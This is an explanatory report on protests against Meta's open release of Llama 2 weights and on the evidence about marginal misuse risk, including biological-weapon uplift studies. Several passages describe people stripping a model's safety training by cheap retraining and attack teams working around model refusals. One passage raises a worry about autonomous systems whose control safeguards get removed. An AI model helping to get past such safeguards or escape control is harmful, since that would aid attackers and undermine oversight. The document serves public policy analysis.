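Although the October protest was bigger, Elmore thought the September one at Meta had been more successful. She told The Inside View that she could hardly keep up with journalists' interest in September, and that they were less interested in October. She suspected that many of them already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them an occasion to say them. Protesting outside a company's office also makes the target obvious, whereas the October protest was in a San Francisco park and was about a meeting in another country. She took this into account when she chose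 OpenAI for her next protest, in February 2024.

She also wondered whether the Meta protest had benefited from being the first of its kind in the United States. It wasn't the first, though it may have been the first at Meta. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, lists 11 earlier protests, including one at OpenAI in San Francisco in May 2023 and one at the United Nations building in New York in June. The list marks the Meta protest as "not officially PauseAI".

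Elmore was less satisfied with the message. She told Miles that the argument about weights was more complicated to explain than she had expected, and that she felt much happier just saying "pause AI until it's safe". Miles said that a long list of complaints lets opponents answer the weakest one and appear to win. Elmore thought this was true of arguments but wasn't sure it was true of advocacy, where people may join for different reasons.

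She later founded PauseAI US and then moved from San Francisco to Washington. She told the podcaster Liron Shapira that the organization's work was increasingly about helping people talk to their elected representatives.

The protests in San Francisco grew, but Meta was no longer the main target. In July 2026 hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*. Meta had kept its newest large model closed that spring, so the old complaint would have made less sense against it. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, but Bay Area activists rallied outside OpenAI again that month. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes their demands as a freeze on rapid AI development, which would apply to open and closed models alike, and more thoughtful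 regulation from Congress.

### Whether Meta changed anything

Meta kept publishing weights after the protest. Ten months later, in July 2024, it released a new generation of Llama models, the kind of release Elmore had wanted to prevent. Time reported Meta's claim that the largest was the first open-source model to reach the frontier of AI capabilities.

Meta's commercial position had changed by the time it closed a major model in April 2026, and that change is a more likely reason for the decision than an afternoon's protest two and a half years earlier. The protest also can't have caused Zuckerberg's willingness to reconsider openness as AI approached superintelligence, because he told senators about it on 13 September 2023, six days before Elmore announced her plans.

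Meta later committed to test a model by retraining it in dangerous fields before deciding whether to publish its weights, the change that comes closest to the protesters' concerns. But researchers had been showing since 2023 how easily users could remove safety training, and OpenAI had already run such a test on its own open-weight models. The commitment also sets out a procedure for releasing weights, which the protesters had asked Meta to stop doing.

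## How much harm the released weights made possible

By autumn 2023, few safety critics or supporters of the release doubted that someone with the weights could make Llama 2 answer requests it was trained to refuse. They disagreed about how much a wrongdoer would gain from the answers, and argued about it face to face on 13 September 2023 at the closed Senate forum where Zuckerberg defended open models.

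### The anthrax exchange

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes technology companies, told the forum that his team had stripped Meta's safety controls from Llama 2 in a few hours for $800, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald. He said the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon, which senators who attended later identified as anthrax. Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find the information on the internet, according to two people who spoke to the Post anonymously.

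Accounts differ on whether Harris's team had retrained the model or only prompted it. SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023) reported that his organization was able to "coax" the answer from Llama 2, which sounds like prompting alone. The Post's account is more specific, and prompting alone would be unlikely to cost $800. Lermen and colleagues soon retrained the largest chat model for less than that. Harris's team most likely retrained the model first and then prompted it, which would fit both accounts.

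Accounts of Zuckerberg's reply also differ. Senators remembered him saying that people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that YouTube had no such guides and that Llama 2 gave more detail than they would have. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, which summarizes a Politico story, reports that he found the same information through a Google search while the room laughed. A search would be better evidence than a remark, but Benzinga's account is secondhand and the Post's report mentions no search. SiliconANGLE adds that Zuckerberg agreed open models carry some risk.

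None of these accounts includes the model's size, the prompts or the answer, or mentions that an expert checked the answer. Without such a check, nobody can tell whether Llama 2's instructions were usable. There is some reason to doubt that they were. A week after the release, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could help unskilled people develop biological weapons (Reuters, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*). But he didn't expect AI to be able to supply all the missing steps for another two to three years. Anthropic's best model was more capable than Llama 2 at the time, so Llama 2 probably couldn't supply them either.

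In his prepared remarks to the forum, Zuckerberg listed "selecting the data to train with" among the ways to make a model safer, but Meta had done little of this for Llama 2.

### What marginal risk means

Harris showed that the model would answer, and Zuckerberg replied that the answer was already available. Neither said how much the release had raised the chance of an attack, which is called its marginal risk. If 600 of 1,000 people can write a convincing scam email with a search engine and 650 can do it with a downloaded model, the model has enabled 50 more people to write one.

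A simple formula separates the things that matter:

added harm = *H* × (*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀)

Here *H* is the average harm from one successful attempt, *n* is the number of people who try, and *p* is each person's chance of success. The subscript 1 marks values with the release, and 0 marks values without it. Fraud has a large *n* and a fairly small *H*, while biological attacks have a tiny *n* and possibly an enormous *H*.

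Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
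6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The 25 authors included Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, who disagreed about Llama's license. They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct but doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk.

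Using the framework, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models low for finding software flaws, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators had made these much easier to produce than photo-editing software had, there were already victims, and the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, so nobody could stop them from spreading.

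Testing Harris's claim would take at least three groups of people with similar skills, each given the same task and the same amount of time. One group would use only the internet, one would also have the retrained Llama 2, and one would have a closed model such as ChatGPT. Experts who didn't know which group had written which plan would check each for errors and missing steps. If the Llama 2 group did no better than the internet group, Zuckerberg would be right about this model, even if its answers sounded frightening. If the Llama 2 group did much better, pointing out that every detail was somewhere online would be a poor defense, because few would-be attackers could find the details, recognize the correct ones and put them together.

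The group with the closed model matters because someone without Llama 2 could have tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards instead. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* acknowledges that this is possible with closed models, but says their makers can block a trick once they learn of it and ban the user. Since Llama 2 contained about as much knowledge as the free ChatGPT, its main advantage to a wrongdoer was that they could use it in private and keep access to it permanently.

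Jeffrey Ladish, who had retrained Llama 2 with Lermen, agreed that people evaluating these risks should compare models with what is already available. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024), he said that a model that saves a few seconds over Google makes "basically no difference". He also said that the retrained Llama 2 would answer anything but was "just not that smart", so it wasn't much help for many tasks.

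### Studies of help with biological weapons

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing Harris's claim on Llama 2 itself. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked each to play an openly malicious terrorist trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it is unlikely to cause another severe pandemic.

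Each participant put questions to two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model and could also search the web. The researchers called one version "Base", but it was Meta's chat model with its safety training intact. Outsiders had retrained the other, "Spicy", to answer everything, for about $200. The researchers then spent about $20 training it further on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

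The chat model refused almost all openly malicious requests, while the retrained one nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the retrained model much more useful. In the one to three hours they had, none of them got enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. They lost a lot of time to invented citations and false facts. The researchers could get everything on their checklist from the retrained model in under an hour, but they already knew which answers to ignore.

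This result is weak evidence for either side. If each participant had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all 17 would fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁷, which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 16 percent. The failures therefore don't show that Llama 2 was harmless, or that it helped, since no group used only the internet for comparison. Participants also used both models side by side and could use one model's answer to write a question for the other, so the study can't fully separate the two models' effects.

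Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Kapoor and colleagues summarize their framework, calls the study a "cautionary tale" for this reason. When they scored the study, they found it was missing four of the framework's six steps: the existing risk, evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defense, and uncertainty. The objection is particularly strong here because the study's researchers had written their checklist from online sources and scientific publications, so a skilled person could have found everything on it without Llama 2.

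Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was available elsewhere. They argued only that a chatbot makes it easier to understand the information and to judge whether a plan could work. People constantly ask chatbots for things they could look up, and an attacker may do the same. This is a reasonable argument that a chatbot adds some risk, but only a comparison with the internet could show whether the added risk is large.

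Their policy proposal was milder than the ban on open models that Stanford HAI says they essentially recommended. They did think that withholding weights seemed necessary to prevent mass harm from very capable future systems. But the law they proposed would make developers who release weights, or fail to protect them, liable for catastrophes above a set size and require them to carry insurance. A harmless model would be cheap to insure, and premiums would rise with a model's knowledge of biology.

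*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial by RAND, an American research institute, in which teams played attackers and planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Teams had up to seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Judges then scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

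The trial used two models, which AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, identifies only as A and B in its account of the results. Compared with the internet-only plans, those made with model A scored 0.12 points higher and those made with model B scored 0.56 points lower. The average difference was a drop of 0.22 points, with a *p*-value of 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk". Because the models are unnamed, the trial can't be treated as a test of Llama 2, let alone of a retrained version.

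"Not measurably" is the right wording, because a trial like this could easily miss a small but important effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people a year try to cause a pandemic and a model raises each one's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The model would then add 0.045 successful attacks a year, or 45,000 expected deaths a year if each attack killed a million people. In a trial that counted only successes, with 100 teams in each group, probably no team would succeed with the internet alone and about one would succeed with the model. Judges' scores can detect smaller improvements but depend heavily on who happens to be in each team. Mouton and colleagues wanted to test more models with more researchers to make such trials more sensitive.

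According to AI CERTs, the highest-scoring team in the trial concentrated on getting around the models' refusals. One team's score can't show whether the model or the people produced the result, but it does suggest that a future trial should include a model that never refuses, which users of open weights can have.

Stanford HAI reports that an OpenAI study also found no significant advantage over the internet alone. Both studies measured planning or information, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. If those are the main obstacles, even a large improvement in planning would add little risk.

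In July 2024, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, from the US agency NTIA, found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting weights at the time or to conclude that restrictions "will never be appropriate in the future". NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks and leave the weights of existing systems available.

NTIA argued against a ban partly because it would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they needed. That is a good argument for allowing the release of a weak model like Llama 2, whose effects people could study at fairly low risk. The argument is weaker for models closer to a dangerous level, because people would find out that a release was a mistake only after the weights had spread.

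### What people have traced to Llama 2

In June 2023, before Meta released Llama 2, US senators wrote to Zuckerberg warning of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. Checking such a forecast requires finding the harm and tracing it to a particular model. The cases cited most often in the dispute prove less than people sometimes claim.

| Case | Model | What it establishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
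| "Uncensored" copies posted online within two days of the release | Llama 2, 7 billion | People removed the refusals at once; no victim is known |
| Harris's anthrax test | Llama 2, probably retrained | The model answered; its accuracy is unknown |
| ChatBIT, a Chinese military research project | Llama 2 or the first LLaMA | Researchers ignored Meta's terms; military use in practice is unknown |
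| Fake sexual images of real people | Open image generators | Serious harm to real people, but not from Llama 2, which produces only text |
| Automated search for software flaws | Not established | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful criminal use of open models by February 2024 |
| Fraud, spam and harassment | Not established | Retrained Llama 2 could write the text; the amount of actual use is unknown |

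The report by Gopal and colleagues on the uncensored copies is good evidence that people wanted a model without refusals. But many people want one for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or avoiding lectures about a dessert's name, so a download count would show how much interest there was in such a model but not how often people used it to commit crimes.

Criminals also exaggerate, because sellers of criminal software have good reason to advertise AI whether or not it works. Kapoor and colleagues mention dark-web advertisements for tools that supposedly find software flaws automatically, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

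The evidence of harm is stronger for image generators than for Llama 2. Investigators found altered pictures of identifiable people and could connect some of them to open models. Text is harder to trace, because a scam email written with Llama 2 looks much like one written with another chatbot or by a person. A criminal can also run the model on a private computer, where no company keeps a record of the conversation. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues says that misuse of open-weight models in general is harder to trace because people can run them where nobody monitors them.

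The lack of cases traced to Llama 2 is stronger evidence that it didn't cause a biological attack than that it didn't help with fraud. Investigators would examine a biological attack for years, and nobody has publicly connected one to Llama 2, so it very probably did not cause one. But it could have helped with thousands of frauds without leaving any sign. Most of those frauds might have happened anyway, since scammers also had templates, translation software and ChatGPT.

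On the available evidence, Llama 2 probably caused little harm that other tools would not have made possible. This conclusion is fairly secure for mass-casualty weapons, because the model was weak and no attack followed, but it is closer to a guess for fraud and harassment.

### What carries over to stronger models

Supporters of open release can fairly cite this record against the claim that Llama 2 was already a grave danger. Richard Ngo's expectation that the early Llama models would do more good than harm has held up better than Elmore's warning. But the record is much weaker evidence on whether publishing weights is a good policy for later models.

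Llama 2 performed poorly on grade-school math and referred participants in Gopal's study to papers that didn't exist. If a model is too weak to help someone build a weapon, releasing it won't cause that harm, even if its developer tested it poorly. A lack of harm after release could therefore mean that the model was too weak or that few people tried to misuse it. The developer needs to know which explanation is right before releasing a more capable model.

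Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that a low marginal risk today does not rule out a higher one later, and models have changed a great deal since then. Meta could not rule out that its Muse Wonder models, without safeguards, posed a high risk of chemical and biological misuse, and it has kept their weights private. But other developers' open models tend to catch up with closed ones within months, so the question of whether a model poses that risk will soon arise for one that anyone can download, if it hasn't already.

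OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible is the best published evidence on an open-weight model from 2025. The results were reassuring, but the test is more than a year old and applies only to that model.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appears in a closed model in December will be available to download by the following summer.

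Ladish thought cybercrime was the easiest misuse to predict. He told Filan that few people want to start a pandemic, but ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, is already a large industry. Its members will use AI if it helps them. In the formula above, *n* is large, so even a small increase in *p* would produce many more victims.

The delay also helps defenders. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk in software security, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would use them. A gap of six or seven months is consistent with the first assumption, because a software company can search its own code for flaws with a closed model before criminals can download an equally good one. The second assumption is more doubtful for small organizations with old software. Epoch estimated how far open models lag in ability, not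 how much damage follows.

Critics' forecasts need the same scrutiny as Meta's record. Gopal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that current models had arguably not reached the point where releasing them does more harm than good, and added, "Future models will." The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended in the summer of 2026. Models did become far more capable, as Amodei and Gopal's group expected, but they had warned about what people would do with that capability.

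A forecast of mass harm comes true only if someone wants to cause it, gets the model, obtains the materials, does the practical work, gets past the defenses, and succeeds where the internet or an older model would not have been enough. A high score on a biology exam raises the estimate of *p*₁, the chance of success with the model, but doesn't measure it. Neither does Meta's statement about Muse Wonder, since a company can fail to rule out a danger because its tests are too crude. The chance of success without the model, *p*₀, has risen too, because an attacker without the latest open model has better alternatives in 2026 than in 2023.

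Ladish had a different objection, that the marginal-risk framework left out what he considered the most important question. Kapoor and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not consider scenarios in which AI systems take over. Ladish worried that if companies kept publishing more powerful weights, someone might eventually use them to build systems that act on their own and improve themselves. A competitor in a hurry might remove the safeguards that keep such a system under control because they slow it down. A trial that compares a chatbot with a search engine can't test this danger, because it doesn't come from a person looking for information.

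That makes the worry hard to settle with evidence, and supporters of open release can reasonably ask for more than a scenario before giving up existing benefits. But the experience with Llama 2 doesn't show that the worry is unfounded, because the model was nowhere near able to do such things.

Researchers could get much better evidence about misuse by people than either side had at the Senate forum. They could retrain a current open-weight model as an attacker would, give it to one group, give a second group the internet and last year's open models, and have experts compare the results. Meta reported no trial of this kind in its announcement of Muse Spark Open, its most capable open-weight model.
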